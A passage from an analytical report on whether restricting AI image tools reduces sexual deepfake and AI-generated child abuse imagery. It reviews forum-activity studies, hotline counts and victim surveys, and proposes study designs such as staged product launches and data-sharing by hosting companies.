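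2. They gathered the same counts for sections of that forum devoted to other sexual material.
3. They found the weighted average of those other sections that best matched the deepfake section before 28 April 2025, when the House voted.
4. They used the same weights to predict the deepfake section's activity after that date, and compared the prediction with what happened.

If Yⱼₜ is the activity of comparison section j in week t and wⱼ is its weight, the estimated effect on a deepfake section with activity Yₜ is

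Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ.

They repeated the analysis, treating each comparison section in turn as the affected one, to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. A rank of 1 means that a section departed from its prediction more sharply than any other, relative to how well the prediction had fitted before.

| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from prediction | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
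| Site A, AI and fakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, AI and fakes: new contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The 4chan section is a reasonable measure of demand for sexual deepfakes. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for one, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues.

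Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between platforms instead of suppressing it. The results are strong evidence against a lasting fall on these forums, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise. Activity on Site A began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, before either event. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which disturbed the counts just before the vote.

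The comparison sections also can't control for better image generators. If these arrived in the spring of 2025, they would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in sections for ordinary pornography, and the method would have attributed the whole difference to the events. The size of the rise fits this explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of 134 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier at the end than on average, its former users can't account for most of the increase.

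The study also concerns sites where people share and request deepfakes. Closing such a site does not change what any generator can do, so even a perfect result would not show what happens when a developer removes an ability from a model.

### Counts of detected material

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, a small share of all the abuse material it handles.

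The increase is alarming, and too large to be explained by chance or a small change in procedure. But it doesn't show whether safer design works. Video generators improved a great deal between the two years, so the count could have risen even if every mainstream company had made its product perfectly safe. The count also depends on what the public reports, where analysts search and whether they can tell that a video is artificial. The Foundation's analysts sometimes recognise AI imagery only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. If the imagery becomes more realistic, the number they identify as AI-made could fall while offenders make more.

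The count also doesn't show which tools the offenders would have used if a developer had restricted the ones they chose. Many had specialised alternatives. In December 2025 the Foundation's analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. Restricting a public chatbot will do little to stop that forum's members, but it may stop people who would never look for such a forum.

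### Asking the people affected

Surveys can find victims whose pictures never reached a hotline. Hawkins and colleagues cite two from before the Civitai ban. In one, 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. In the other, 13% of British teenagers reported some experience with a sexually explicit deepfake.

Neither figure measures the rate of victimisation. A thousand students can know about one deepfake, so the American figure could rise because of gossip while the number of victims stayed the same. Counts of known cases, by contrast, miss victims whose cases never became public. Ding and colleagues cite one such tally from 2026, of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide.

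A useful survey would ask people each year, in the same words, whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them in the past year. It would miss people who don't know that a deepfake of them exists. It would need about 3,800 respondents each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2% in the share answering yes.

### The study that could answer the question

Ding and colleagues want researchers to study the "ripple effects" of restrictions, and suggest Civitai's ban as a case to study. A study of safe design would need to follow the restricted tool, its substitutes and the victims at the same time.

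The main outcome should be the number of people depicted, because the number of pictures depends heavily on a few prolific users. Researchers could survey potential victims and track completed edits at mainstream assistants, visits to nudify sites and downloads of adapters. Changes in use of the restricted tool and its substitutes would give d, and the survey would show whether fewer people were harmed.

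The best comparison would come from a staged launch. A company could release a new photo-editing feature in a randomly chosen half of 40 countries, and in the rest six months later. If victims became more common only where the feature was available, it would have caused additional abuse. If visits to nudify sites fell there while the number of victims stayed the same, users would have switched tools. A staged launch is easier to justify than withholding a safeguard from half the countries, because the comparison group only waits for a product.

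To compare removal with filtering, the company could release two versions of the editor, one that cannot draw nude bodies and one that can but has a filter to block them. Both should keep the usual protections against other abuse. The researchers would need to survey more people than in the simple example above, because victims' experiences within one country are likely to be related.

The effect of the European ban would be harder to isolate. Researchers could compare EU countries with similar countries outside the EU, starting before the amendments entered into force in July 2026 and continuing for at least a year after December. The comparison would be less reliable if companies changed their products worldwide or Europeans used VPNs to reach foreign sites. A study of a new open-weight model should last until the older models seem outdated, since users have little reason to switch before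 then.

A smaller study could observe displacement directly. Researchers would record which sites volunteers visit and check how often someone opens a nudify site soon after an assistant refuses a request. Few abusers would volunteer, so the study would need a large existing panel, such as those used in market research. It would also need strict protection for panel members.

To show whether abuse falls or moves to other tools, companies would have to share weekly counts, by country, of attempted, refused and completed edits to photographs of people, along with the date of every change to a model or filter. App stores would need to provide installation counts for apps they later removed, and model-sharing sites would need to provide download counts for deleted models. Services that run models for other businesses would also have to disclose usage. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful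 models in their study available through two such services, but neither service publishes how often customers use them.

Nudify operators are unlikely to cooperate with researchers, but their cooperation may not be necessary. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided sign-in for 53. Those three companies could supply weekly totals for much of the industry without sharing any images or customer names.
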